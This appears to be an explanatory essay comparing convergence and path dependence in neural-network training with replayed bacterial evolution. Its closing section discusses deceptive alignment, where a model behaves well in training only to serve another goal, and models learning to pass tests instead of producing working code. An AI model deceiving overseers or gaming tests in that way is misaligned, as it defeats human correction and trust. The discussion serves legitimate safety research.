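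There were five labels, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The network soon reached 50% accuracy by choosing between the two labels in the sequence and stayed there for a while. Then its accuracy rose suddenly to 99.99% as induction heads formed in the second layer.

A simple calculation shows how gradual learning can produce such a jump. Suppose that a circuit has three parts with strengths a, b and c, and works only as well as their product. If the ideal product is 1 and the loss is ½(1 − abc)², gradient descent changes a at the rate

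da/dt = bc(1 − abc).

When all three strengths are 0.1, this rate is only about 0.01, because strengthening one part barely reduces the loss while the others are weak. As all three grow, each speeds up the others, and the loss falls abruptly. If b and c are already 1, the rate for a starts at 0.9 and the loss falls smoothly from the beginning.

Singh and colleagues used this idea to find the parts of the real circuit. From the start of training, they fixed some of the network's internal activity at the values a working circuit would produce, which they call clamping, and let the network learn the rest. For simplicity, they used a network with only one active head in the second layer.

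| What the researchers supplied | What the network still had to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Suddenly after a plateau, over about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much as before |
| Attention to the previous token and copying it forward | Matching and copying the label | More sharply, over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the label | The first-layer part and matching | Suddenly after a short plateau, over about 50,000 steps |
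| The first-layer part and copying the label | Matching | More smoothly |
| The first-layer part and matching | Copying the label | Smoothly |

The researchers concluded that three parts interact to produce the jump. One head passes information about the preceding token forward, and the induction head matches the current character with its earlier copy, then copies the label to the output. Earlier studies had focused on the first two parts and often assumed that copying was easy. But when the researchers increased the number of labels, copying took much longer to learn and matching did not. When they increased the number of characters, matching took much longer and copying did not. Either change delayed the jump, so the same delay can have different causes inside the network.

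Clamping shows which parts delay the circuit's formation, but not whether the network needs them, because the researchers supplied parts rather than removing them.

### Blocking individual heads

In the same study, Singh and colleagues tested whether the network needed all eight heads in its second layer, which had all come to behave like induction heads to some degree. They retrained the network from the same starting weights with only one of these heads switched on throughout, and repeated this for each head. Whichever head was left on, the network learned the task almost perfectly, though later than the full network did.

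The order in which heads formed in the full network did not simply reflect how fast each could learn by itself. Head 3 formed first in the full network and was also the fastest by itself. Head 1 formed second, but was the third slowest by itself. The researchers suggest that the presence of Head 3 may have helped Head 1 form sooner.

No particular head was therefore necessary. But the researchers did not test whether a network could solve the task without any induction head, so the mechanism itself may still be necessary in this setting. Different heads can fill the role, but the network may still need some of them to carry out the same steps.

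The finished network was also hard to interpret by removing parts. Accuracy was about 98% both with only Head 3 active and with every head active except Head 3. Removing any other single head had almost no effect. As with the backup gates in the evolved motion detectors, a part can be useful even if removing it does no harm.

Some parts also change roles during training. Early on, the first-layer heads contributed directly to the network's answers, possibly through simple associations between tokens. By the end, blocking this direct contribution reduced accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. The second-layer heads still depended on the first layer for information about preceding tokens. This test covered the first layer as a whole, so it doesn't show that any single head changed roles.

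### Suppressing a structure while a network learns

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv et al., 2023) blocked a more general structure in BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words. In ordinary training, some of BERT's attention heads come to specialize in grammatical relations. One might connect verbs with their objects, and another nouns with the adjectives that describe them. The researchers call this syntactic attention structure.

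In all three ordinary runs, the syntactic structure appeared abruptly as the loss began to fall steeply. The model then became much better at telling acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones, such as a sentence that correctly uses "themselves" from the same sentence with "himself". This order was consistent, but 25 BERT models that other researchers had trained with different seeds gave reason to doubt that the structure mattered. Those with a stronger syntactic structure were no better at grammar or at predicting words.

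To test whether the structure was necessary, Chen and colleagues changed the training objective to

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words).

A positive λ penalizes the structure and a negative λ rewards it. In some runs the penalty or reward lasted throughout training, and in others there was only a penalty at the beginning. The table gives averages over three seeds. Guessing would score 50% on the grammar test.

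| Training | Word-prediction loss at 100,000 steps | Grammar at 100,000 steps | Word-prediction loss at 300,000 steps | Grammar at 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Structure suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |
| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |

When Chen and colleagues suppressed the structure throughout training, the model's grammatical ability never improved suddenly as it usually does. But its loss still dropped suddenly at about step 6,000, earlier than in ordinary training, so it was learning something else. It improved first at filling gaps in long passages and only later at filling gaps in short phrases. Its attention also depended less on how close words were. Chen and colleagues infer that it relied on the general content of a passage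 instead of local grammar.

The structure therefore seems necessary for normal grammatical ability, but not for learning to predict words reasonably well. The suppressed model still scored above 50%, however, so it had learned some grammar by other means. The penalty also discouraged every head from connecting grammatically related words for any purpose, and the researchers acknowledge that it could have affected some factor closely related to the structure. Still, the jump in grammatical ability followed the structure even when they changed the point in training at which the structure appeared.

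The effect also depended on when the penalty was lifted. After a brief suppression, the structure formed sooner and more strongly than usual. After a long one, it never made its usual jump. A model that had completed the alternative route could not then take the ordinary one. Results were worst when the penalty was lifted while the alternative was forming.

Briefly suppressed models had a small advantage at 100,000 steps, but by 300,000 steps it was gone and their loss was about the same as that of ordinary models. Their representations, measured by CKA, were also about as similar to those of ordinary models as those of two ordinary seeds were to each other. However, their predictions still differed from those of ordinary models more than the predictions of two ordinary seeds usually differ.

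### Testing whether a structure is vestigial

Saphra, who took part in this research, has argued that some structures in trained networks are vestigial, left over from earlier in training. The suppression experiment is evidence against this explanation for syntactic attention, but it is not decisive, because suppressing a structure throughout training can show that it matters at some stage but not that it still matters at the end.

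Removing the structure from a finished network is also an incomplete test. Chen and colleagues point out that a network may learn to compensate for a useless part, for instance by cancelling its output, and then perform badly when the part is removed. A better test would suppress the structure late in training and give the network time to adjust. If the network's grammar recovered, the structure would probably be vestigial.

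The class-specific neurons that Saphra described in image classifiers are a better candidate for a vestigial structure. Some classifiers had done better without them, but a follow-up study that Chen and colleagues cite found that networks need such neurons for a short time early in training. Other structures may never have had a use. Evolutionary biologists call a trait a spandrel if it arose only as a side effect of something else, and the human chin may be one.

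### When predictions follow the same path

The experiments so far compare routes by the parts that form, but the routes look much more alike when researchers compare them by the network's predictions.

In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers in 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The configurations differed in architecture, size, training method and starting weights. The researchers saved each network at about 70 points in training, which gave 151,407 sets of predictions.

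They treated each set as a single point in a space of 450,000 dimensions, because a network assigns probabilities to ten classes for each of 50,000 photographs and the tenth probability follows from the other nine. The distance between two networks was

d = −average over photographs of log Σ √(p × q),

where p and q are the probabilities that the two networks give to a class, and the sum covers all ten classes. Suppose that one network is 90% sure a photograph shows a cat and gives 10% to a dog, while another gives 50% to each. The sum is √0.45 + √0.05 = 0.89, so that photograph contributes 0.11. If the two networks agreed exactly, it would contribute nothing.

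Three dimensions captured 76% of the structure in these distances, and 50 captured 98%, so most networks stayed close to the same low-dimensional region of a much larger space. To compare whole routes, Mao and colleagues matched networks that had made equal progress towards the correct answers, so differences in speed did not affect the comparison. Architecture separated the routes most clearly, followed by training method, while starting weights made very little difference. Larger networks followed much the same route as smaller ones of similar design, only faster. The researchers also trained some networks on random labels first, which moved them far from the usual starting point. Once given the correct labels, these networks soon joined the common route.

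Some of this similarity was inevitable because the routes began and ended at nearly the same points. Almost every network begins by giving all classes about the same probability, and most of these networks ended with no errors on the training photographs. The routes between those points could still have differed. On the shortest route, a network would learn every photograph at the same rate, but none of the networks did this. They may have learned easy photographs first and confusing ones later. On new photographs, where their final answers differed, networks with different architectures followed more distinct routes.

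*An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes the small number of dimensions to the task rather than to the networks' limited flexibility. Its argument rests on linear networks, which follow similar routes and are simple enough to analyze mathematically. If this is right, the common route is better evidence about the photographs than about the circuits that form.

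Comparing predictions also leaves out what happens inside the networks. Two networks could improve on the same photographs in the same order but form their circuits in different layers, just as Trott's networks formed previous-token heads in different layers. The permutation networks also show that we shouldn't expect every task to have a common order.

### Training as movement between hidden states

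In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared routes by the networks' weights, which they summarized at each saved point with 14 statistics, such as the average size of the weights and how much they varied. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which sorts the saved points into a few states and estimates how training moves between them. Williams and colleagues used the same type of model for the evolution of C4 photosynthesis.

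They trained networks from 40 random seeds on each of several tasks. On modular addition, some runs went directly from the first state to the one in which the network answered new sums correctly. Others passed through one or two additional states and took thousands of epochs longer. The researchers call a state a detour if some runs succeed without visiting it and runs that spend more time there tend to learn more slowly. The share of time a run spent in each state accounted for 98% of the variation in learning time.

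Unlike the modular addition networks, the image classifiers all took one route. All 40 runs on CIFAR-100, a version of the photograph task with 100 classes, went through the same states in the same order. This difference came from how the networks were set up. When Hu and colleagues removed two of the image classifier's standard components for stabilizing training, its route forked, with an average of about 3,500 steps to reach the target accuracy on one branch and 7,300 on the other. When they added a stabilizing component to the modular addition networks and used smaller batches of data, the networks learned about 30 times faster and all took a single route.

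The number of routes can therefore vary for the same task. It also depends on how training is described, since a model with more states could split one route into several. Even when routes really differ, a network that takes a detour could still arrive at the same circuit, such as the same method for adding numbers. Summary statistics of the weights would not show which method it used.

van der Wal and colleagues applied the same technique to their 50 language-model runs, using five states for each size. In 48 of the runs, the networks moved through the states in a single line. In the 160-million-weight models, the four moves between states occurred on average at steps 2,000, 18,000, 61,000 and 100,000, with little variation between seeds. The exceptions were two of the ten 410-million-weight models. They returned to earlier states, their loss suddenly spiked, and they ended with unusually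 poor scores. Their routes had begun to differ well before their scores fell. But a forecast of the final scores was reliable only with at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, which is too late to save much computing.

Nearly all the runs followed one line, but their answers often differed. Agreement between seeds, measured by Cohen's kappa, settled at about 0.5, where 1 means identical answers and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. If each of four possible answers were equally common, two models with this kappa would agree on about 62% of questions. Kappa was higher around step 1,000, at about 0.7, but probably only because the untrained models all favoured the same wrong answers. Some of the later disagreement may reflect guessing, as many of the questions were difficult for these small models.

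### Seeds that end in two groups

Sometimes the seed affects whether a network acquires an ability at all. In 2025 Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained many small transformers and tested them on longer sequences than they had seen in training. For some network sizes, the networks either handled the longer sequences well or mostly failed, depending on the seed, with few in between.

An average score is misleading in such cases. If half the networks score 95% and half score 5%, the average of 50% describes none of them. The split can also make improvement with network size look more abrupt than it is. Suppose the proportion of successful seeds rises gradually from 10% to 90% as networks get larger. A researcher who trains one network of each size may see a series of failures followed by a success, and conclude that the ability appears suddenly.

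Finding two groups of outcomes does not establish that training took two routes to one circuit. The failed networks may have taken a different route or stopped partway along the same one, possibilities that Saphra and her co-authors had to consider for their clusters of text classifiers. To count routes to a circuit, researchers first have to identify the runs that formed it, then look for differences among those runs.

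### Measuring stages with the local learning coefficient

Researchers in developmental interpretability try to understand a network by dividing its training into stages and finding out what forms in each. They look for changes in the shape of the loss landscape around the network, rather than choosing a structure in advance and watching for it. Their main measure is the local learning coefficient, which comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed.

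The coefficient measures how freely the weights can change without much effect on the loss. Take the network's current weights, and consider all nearby weights whose loss is higher by at most a small amount ε. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as

volume ≈ constant × ε^λ,

and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. (The full formula can also include a logarithm of ε.)

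Suppose a network has only two weights, x and y. If the loss is x² + y², the region where the loss is below ε is a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is x², y can change freely and the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. Making ε a hundred times smaller reduces the disc's area a hundredfold but the strip's only tenfold. A low coefficient means that many changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, and in this sense the network is simpler.

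Nobody can calculate such a volume directly for a network with millions of weights. Researchers estimate the coefficient by making many small random changes around the current weights and measuring how much the loss rises on average:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss nearby − loss at the current weights),

where n is the number of training examples and β controls how far the random changes can go. Weights that matter more confine the changes more tightly, which the formula takes into account.

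In 2024, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues used this measure to divide a small two-layer language model's training into stages. They placed the boundaries where the coefficient briefly levelled off, then used other methods to find out what the model had learned. It learned common word pairs first, then longer phrases, and then formed previous-token heads followed by induction heads, which is the order one would expect from the mechanism.

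A 2025 study by George Wang and colleagues measured the coefficient for one attention head at a time, by changing only that head's weights, and plotted it over the course of training. Heads with similar curves often had similar functions, so the curves helped to separate induction heads from heads that had memorized common phrases. The researchers also measured the coefficient using only certain kinds of text. Measuring it on computer code, which is very repetitive, helped to distinguish the induction heads.

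These curves describe how a head develops, so they could help researchers compare routes across seeds without first deciding what each head does. But a coefficient is a single number, and heads with different functions can have the same one. Similar curves are therefore a reason to examine two heads, but they don't prove that the heads developed in the same way.

### Bayesian transitions and training runs

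The theory behind the coefficient also offers an explanation for why stages occur, but it is an explanation of a different process. Singular learning theory describes Bayesian learning, in which a learner considers all possible weights at once and gives each a probability based on the data. With n examples, it favours the region of weights with the smallest value of

n × loss + λ × ln n.

The first term favors accuracy and the second favors simplicity. Suppose a complex region has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one, but a coefficient 8 higher. The Bayesian learner stays in the simple region until about 7,100 examples, when 0.01 × n overtakes 8 × ln n, and then switches to the complex one.

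A training run, by contrast, has one set of weights and changes them in small steps, often while the number of examples in the dataset stays the same. It cannot jump to a distant region just because that region has become preferable. It might stay where it is because no path of decreasing loss leads out, or pass through a region that the Bayesian learner would never favour. Training can therefore change suddenly without a corresponding Bayesian transition, and some Bayesian transitions may not occur in any training run.

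*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) makes this distinction explicit. It compares the two kinds of transition in a network small enough to analyze mathematically, and hypothesizes a connection between them. Researchers can estimate the coefficient at any point in training, so the objection does not affect its use as a measurement. But it does mean that researchers cannot predict from the theory alone which stages a network will go through, or whether two seeds will go through them in the same order.

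## Restarting evolution and training from saved points

Researchers often cannot predict from theory whether two runs will go the same way, but they can test this by experiment. They save copies of a population or a network as it changes, restart several copies from each saved point, and count how many reach a particular outcome. If one copy in ten reaches it from an early point and nine in ten do from a later one, something that happened between the two points made the outcome likely, so researchers can look for the cause there.

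### Gould's tape and Conway Morris's reply

The idea goes back to Stephen Jay Gould's 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, in which he imagined rewinding the tape of life and letting it play again. He expected evolution to take "a pathway radically different from the road actually taken" (quoted in *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories*). Gould called evolution's dependence on earlier events contingency. He thought nobody could perform the experiment.

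Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, argues that replaying evolution would produce familiar forms of life. In *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable*, he notes that bacteria and archaea, two very old branches of microbial life, each evolved a rotating motor to drive a flagellum, the filament that propels the cell. Both branches also produced species that tolerate extreme heat or salt. He suggests that microbes on other planets might therefore be more predictable than biologists expect.

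A list of convergences cannot settle the matter, because it leaves out cases in which lineages solved the same problem differently. Woodpeckers dig grubs out of dead wood with their beaks, while the aye-aye, a lemur, uses its teeth and a long thin finger. Geerat Vermeij's more systematic 2006 survey covered 78 major innovations, of which 55 had evolved more than once and 23 apparently only once. The 23 were older on average, so some may have had other origins that left no trace.

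Gould's wording caused some of the disagreement. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, note that he sometimes imagined replaying evolution from identical conditions and sometimes with a small change at the start. So "contingency" came to mean either that identical starting points can lead to different outcomes, or that an outcome depends on particular earlier events. Biologists use three kinds of experiment to study these possibilities, and each has a counterpart in machine learning.

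| Design | With bacteria | With neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel replay: identical copies, same conditions | Twelve populations from one ancestor | Copies with the same starting weights but differently ordered data |
| Analytic replay: restarts from several points in one history | Frozen samples of one population | Saved copies of one network |
| Historical difference: separate histories, then the same conditions | Populations that adapt separately, then all move to a new food | Networks that learn tasks in different orders, then train on the same data |

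The analytic replay comes closest to Gould's idea, but Blount, Lenski and Losos found it in only five of the 51 evolution experiments they surveyed.

### Twelve populations in flasks

The longest parallel replay began in 1988, when Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of *E. coli* from a single clone. The bacteria live in flasks with limited glucose. Every day, researchers transfer a hundredth of each population to fresh medium, and every 500 generations they freeze a sample, which they can later revive.

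The populations have mostly evolved alike. Over 50,000 generations, a typical population became about 70% fitter than the ancestor, while two typical populations differed in fitness by only a few percent, according to Lenski's article *What is adaptation by natural selection?* All 12 also evolved larger cells and faster growth. Beneficial mutations accumulated in many of the same genes, but rarely at the same position in the DNA. The evidence for repetition is therefore strong for fitness, weaker for genes and weakest for individual mutations.

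One population is an exception because it evolved to feed on citrate. The medium contains plenty of citrate, which helps to keep iron available to the cells, but *E. coli* normally cannot feed on it when oxygen is present. This inability is so reliable that biologists use it to help identify the species. In January 2003, the population's flask became unusually cloudy. The researchers suspected contamination, threw the culture away and restarted it from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. Within three weeks it was cloudy again, and tests showed that the bacteria were *E. coli* growing on citrate. The restart was an accidental replay, but not of the trait's origin, because the frozen sample already contained citrate users.

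The ability had first appeared by generation 31,500. None of the other 11 populations had evolved it after more than 65,000 generations.

### Replaying the evolution of citrate use

Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, considered two explanations. The trait might need a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened in any population at any time, in which case restarts from early and late samples should succeed equally often. Or it might need a fairly ordinary mutation that works only after certain others, and then restarts from late samples should succeed more often.

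The researchers restarted the population from clones saved at 16 points in its history and replayed its evolution thousands of times. Citrate use evolved again only in populations that began with clones from generation 20,000 or later. They also tested 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor and 9 trillion cells of 60 clones from the first 15,000 generations, and found no citrate users. As a rule of thumb, if an event never occurs in N trials, its rate is probably below 3/N. For the ancestor, the rate is therefore probably fewer than four cells in ten trillion.

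At least one mutation before generation 20,000 had therefore made the trait easier to evolve, though still unlikely. A later study from Lenski's laboratory measured the growth of 19 citrate users from replays, a small number compared with the thousands of attempts.

Genetic work has since explained much of what happened. *E. coli* has a gene, *citT*, for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but it is normally off when oxygen is present. In the citrate users, a duplication of a stretch of DNA put a copy of *citT* next to a switch that works in oxygen. This allowed only weak growth on citrate, which became much stronger with further copies of the rearranged DNA and a mutation affecting another transport gene, *dctA*. The blog post *Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli* (2008) describes at least three steps, at around generations 20,000, 31,000 and 33,000.

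The preparatory mutations are harder to identify. One candidate changes citrate synthase, an enzyme central to the cell's metabolism. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* reports this mutation in every citrate user and in earlier bacteria on the same branch that could not yet use citrate.

In the original ancestor, the ability to use citrate would have been slightly beneficial. But a rare citrate user could not have competed with the bacteria carrying mutations that improved growth on glucose, which were spreading through the population early on. As the bacteria adapted to glucose, the ability to use citrate became harmful. Later mutations, some of which probably helped the bacteria feed on acetate, made it slightly beneficial again. By then, competition from other mutations had eased, so weak citrate users could survive long enough to improve.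 The same kind of epistasis blocked most orders of the beta-lactamase mutations. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains that without epistasis, later mutations would not depend on earlier ones, and history would not matter in this way.

Once the trait existed, evolution became more repeatable. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* describes 24 new populations founded with citrate users from generation 33,000, half given only citrate and half given citrate and glucose. The LTEE, the long-term experiment's website, reports that many of the same mutations had arisen in separate populations after 2,500 generations. Surprisingly, some populations seemed to have become less fit.

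### Selecting for citrate use directly

In 2016 a team that included Scott Minnich and Carolyn Hovde selected *E. coli* directly for growth on citrate, and citrate users appeared far sooner than they had in Lenski's flasks. In the four that the team sequenced, extra copies of *citT* and *dctA* had formed first, followed by rearrangements that connected *citT* to a new promoter. These changes were equivalent to those in Lenski's population.

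Lenski and his co-authors replied briefly in their 2018 review that isolating these mutants had required "prolonged, intense, and focused selection". Their point is that direct selection favours even a poor citrate user, whereas in the original flasks a citrate user had to compete for glucose with cells that were very good at using it.

The two results are compatible because an outcome can depend heavily on history in one environment and very little in another. Under the original team's conditions, late clones succeeded where early ones failed. The 2016 experiment shows that *E. coli* does not need 31,000 generations of preparation to use citrate, so the long delay was partly due to those conditions. The shared mutations also suggest that the genetic solution is more predictable than the time it takes to evolve.

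Two other researchers cited the 2016 paper for the claim that Lenski's experiment refutes Gould. Minnich and Hovde replied in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025) that their 2016 paper referred to Lenski's early interpretation, when he thought all 12 populations were on the same course. He changed his mind after the citrate users appeared.

### Copying a network during training

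Networks are easier to restart than bacteria, because a saved file holds the exact weights. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used this to find out when the random order of the training data stops affecting where a network ends up:

1. Train an image classifier for k steps and make two copies.
2. Finish training both copies, giving each the images in a different random order and with different random alterations, such as shifts or flips.
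3. Draw a straight line between the two final sets of weights, W₁ and W₂, and measure the error of the networks at 30 points along it.

The networks on the line are weighted averages of the two copies, and the researchers calculated

barrier = (highest error of αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, for α from 0 to 1) − (average error of W₁ and W₂).

They called the network stable from step k if the barrier was below 2 percentage points. The copies then ended in the same connected region of low error, whatever the order of the data after step k. Each result is the average of nine comparisons from three sets of starting weights.

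| Network | Images | Stable after this share of training |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

For every network except LeNet, when the copies were made before any training, the error somewhere on the line between the two trained copies was as high as random guessing, even though both copies were accurate.

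Frankle and colleagues checked whether the result arose because late copies have less training left in which to drift apart. They gave the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 a full-length training run after the split, whatever step it came at, and the barriers were practically the same. The figures for the largest networks are less certain because they come from new images. On the training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 was not stable at any of the points tested.

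A stable network still has most of its learning ahead of it, but its starting weights and the first part of its training have already determined the region in which it will finish. ResNet-20's final region was practically certain after 2,000 of its 63,000 steps. In the bacteria, by contrast, history had made citrate use possible but still improbable by generation 20,000. However, a region of weights is a much less specific outcome than a new metabolic ability.

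The same test helped to explain why researchers can often delete most of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy, yet usually find it hard to train a network with so few weights from scratch. The lottery ticket hypothesis proposes that a new network already contains a small subnetwork, a "winning ticket", that could reach full accuracy if trained alone. Frankle and colleagues found that the smallest subnetworks reached full accuracy only if they passed the stability test. In ResNet-20, a subnetwork with 16.8% of the weights fell 3.2 percentage points short when it restarted from the original starting weights. In larger networks, the subnetworks succeeded if they restarted from weights saved early in training. *Model Merging* (2026), which covers methods for combining trained networks, adds that linearly connected networks with the same starting weights share the same winning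 ticket.

### Why a barrier can appear between identical networks

Two networks that have learned the same thing can still have a high barrier between them, because the neurons in a layer can be reordered without changing what the network does. This property is called permutation symmetry, and it gives a layer of ten neurons about 3.6 million equivalent orders. The straight-line test is sensitive to the order, unlike measures such as CKA.

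The smallest possible example has two hidden neurons, both ReLUs. The first multiplies the input x by 1, and the output adds its result. The second multiplies x by −1, and the output subtracts its result. The network therefore returns x:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x.

Swapping the neurons gives a second network that also returns x, but the networks on the straight line between the two don't. Each weight in the second network is the negative of the corresponding weight in the first. A quarter of the way along the line, the output is therefore x/4, and halfway along, every weight is zero and the output is always zero.

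A rise in error on the straight line between two networks does not mean that they are in isolated valleys. Earlier studies cited by Frankle and colleagues found curved paths of low error between image classifiers with different starting weights, even though the error rose on the straight line.

Passing the test is more informative than failing it. Two copies of a network begin with their neurons in the same order, but during training a neuron in one copy may take on a role that a different neuron has in the other, so the copies can fail the test even if they learned similar solutions. A researcher can check for this by reordering one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible and measuring the barrier again. Two networks that pass can still make their mistakes on different images, even if their error rates are the same.

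### Different histories, then the same training

Historical difference experiments instead start with populations that have separate histories and test whether identical conditions erase the effects of those histories. In an early example, researchers took a clone from each of Lenski's 12 populations after 2,000 generations on glucose, founded three new populations from each clone, and grew them on maltose, another sugar. The clones at first differed greatly in fitness on maltose, but after 1,000 generations their descendants were much more alike. In several later experiments, fitness also converged, though not always fully, while genetic traces of the separate histories remained.

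In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) did something similar with pairs of small convolutional networks. Both networks in a pair began with the same weights, but one learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned 5 to 9 first. Networks tend to forget an old task as they learn a new one, so the two would then differ simply because they had last trained on different digits. Mutlu therefore gave both a final period of training on all ten digits, with the same images in the same order.

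A pair counted as matched once both networks had at least 97% accuracy and were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Sixteen of the 20 pairs matched within 10,000 weight updates. Their representations still differed by an average of 0.139, where 0 means CKA finds no difference between the two layers compared. In five pairs that Mutlu trained for longer, the average difference was 0.153 after 10,000 updates and 0.190 after 50,000. The increase could be due to chance, but the difference was clearly not disappearing.

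The effect also appeared when both tasks used the same ten digits, upright in one task and turned by 90 degrees in the other. All five pairs matched in accuracy, and their representations differed by 0.162.

The networks had arranged much the same information in different ways. Mutlu froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its internal activity. With 500 labelled examples of each digit, the classifiers' average accuracy differed by only 0.09 percentage points between the two histories. With 50 examples, it differed by 0.58 points, so one arrangement was slightly easier to learn from.

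The networks also behaved differently despite their similar accuracy. After 10,000 updates, their average error rates were 1.40% and 1.52%. Two networks can disagree on an image only if at least one of them is wrong, so these two could have disagreed on at most 2.91% of the images. They disagreed on 2.74%, so they made nearly all their mistakes on different images, and both were wrong on fewer than one image in 500.

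Mutlu does not report how far two networks differ if both learn the tasks in the same order and only the order of the images within each task changes, so it is unclear how much of the 0.139 comes from the order of the tasks. If that difference were 0.13, reversing the tasks would have added almost nothing, and if it were 0.02, reversing them would account for most of the 0.139. LeNet's stability on the same digits suggests that the difference from image order alone might be small, but LeNet is a different network, and Frankle and colleagues measured its error along a line, not its CKA.

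Another experiment suggests why a network might keep traces of its history. Training cannot adjust a ReLU neuron's incoming weights while the neuron outputs zero, so a neuron that stops responding during the first task may stay inactive. Mutlu replaced the ReLUs with a version that lets through a small negative signal, and the difference after 50,000 updates fell from 0.155 to 0.115. It fell in all five pairs, but the usual statistical test could not rule out chance. All these experiments used one small network design and simple images of digits, so they show that history can persist but not whether it does in large models.

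### Path dependence and the goals that training produces

Path dependence is the degree to which an end state depends on the route taken as well as on the final objective. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) ask how sensitive a trained model's behaviour is to the details of its training, particularly in situations unlike those it was trained on.

They were concerned that several goals can fit the same training. A model rewarded for code that passes a set of tests might come to aim at working code, or merely at passing tests. Both goals earn the same reward as long as the tests are good, so the reward does not determine which one the model acquires. If path dependence is high, the goal may depend on which ideas the model learned first. If path dependence is low, the goal depends mainly on the data, the objective and any general tendency of training to produce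 certain solutions, such as simple ones.

Hebbar and Hubinger illustrate this with four features. Feature A helps C to form, B helps D to form, and C and D exclude each other. If C makes a model accept correction and D makes it deceptive, the model's behavior could depend on whether A or B forms first. Researchers could then inspect a half-trained model and intervene while it was still easy to change. But two companies with slightly different training procedures might get very different models. With low path dependence, their models would be more alike, but early inspection would be less useful because a later feature might replace both C and D.

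The issue matters most for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because this serves some other goal. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger considers high and low path dependence separately because he thinks the evidence allows either. In the high case, as *Distillation of How Likely Is Deceptive Alignment* explains, a model acquires a rough substitute for the intended goal early in training. The outcome then depends on how that goal changes as the model learns more about its own training. In the low case, Hubinger argues that a bias towards simple models would favour deception.

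Robert Kirk objected to the account of the high case. He argued that a model that learns enough about its training to deceive must also represent the training objective, so replacing its rough goal with that objective might be as easy as making the rough goal long-term. Joe Carlsmith suggested more generally that the route may not matter if training in effect compares deceptive and honest models directly and favours one kind.

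Hebbar and Hubinger list several properties that path dependence might involve, including variation between runs, sensitivity to early interventions and the possibility of predicting the final model from a half-trained one. They suspect that these go together but say they have not proved it. Restart experiments bear on some of these properties. In Frankle and colleagues' classifiers, early randomness affected the final region but later randomness did not, a pattern that would make mid-training inspection useful. An early intervention also had a lasting effect in BERT, where suppressing syntactic attention for a long early period prevented its usual jump even after the penalty ended. In Mutlu's networks, a difference in history had almost no effect on accuracy but was still visible inside the networks, so whether history seems to matter depends on what one measures.

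Path dependence probably also varies between training procedures, as a commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post argued and Hubinger's side accepted. Another commenter cited the regular timing of induction heads as evidence against strong path dependence, but other features can vary even when timing is regular, such as the layers in which Trott's previous-token heads formed.

None of these experiments measured a goal. Two classifiers might treat unfamiliar images differently even if they are in the same region of low error, or alike even if they are in different regions. Saphra's text classifiers are more relevant to goals because their clusters differed in how they generalized. In reinforcement learning, unlike in training these classifiers, a model learns from the results of its own actions, so a small early difference can change what it does and therefore the data it learns from. The citrate-using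 bacteria similarly changed their surroundings as their waste products built up in the flask.

A more direct test would copy the design of the citrate replays. Researchers would save a model at many points during training, continue several copies from each with differently ordered data, and test the finished copies in situations where the possible goals lead to different actions. If the copies from some early point all acted on the same goal, inspecting the model at that point might predict that goal. This would take a lot of compute, since every copy needs the rest of a training run. Even if none of 20 copies turned out deceptive, the true rate of deception could still be as high as 14%.

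## What makes convergence more or less likely

Restart experiments can show when an outcome became likely, but many things change between two saved points, so the timing alone doesn't identify the cause. Biologists explain convergence by selection for the same function, by physical and developmental limits, and by shared genes. Machine-learning researchers look for explanations in the difficulty of the task, the data and the design of the network.

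### Why the same traits and genes recur

*Repeated evolution of similar phenotypes* notes that selection for the same function is the usual explanation for similar traits in distantly related lineages. Mutation and drift alone would rarely produce the same change repeatedly in the same kind of environment. But selection acts on what a trait does, so it can explain why the trait recurs without explaining why the same gene is responsible.

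Gina Conte and her colleagues studied that second problem in *The probability of genetic parallelism and convergence in natural populations*. One of their examples is a physical constraint on resistance to tetrodotoxin, the puffer fish poison that paralyses animals by attaching to the outer pore of their sodium channels. Puffer fish and several snakes have evolved resistance through changes to a few amino acids at that spot, probably because few other changes would stop the poison from attaching. Antifreeze glycoproteins were less constrained and could evolve from two unrelated genes.

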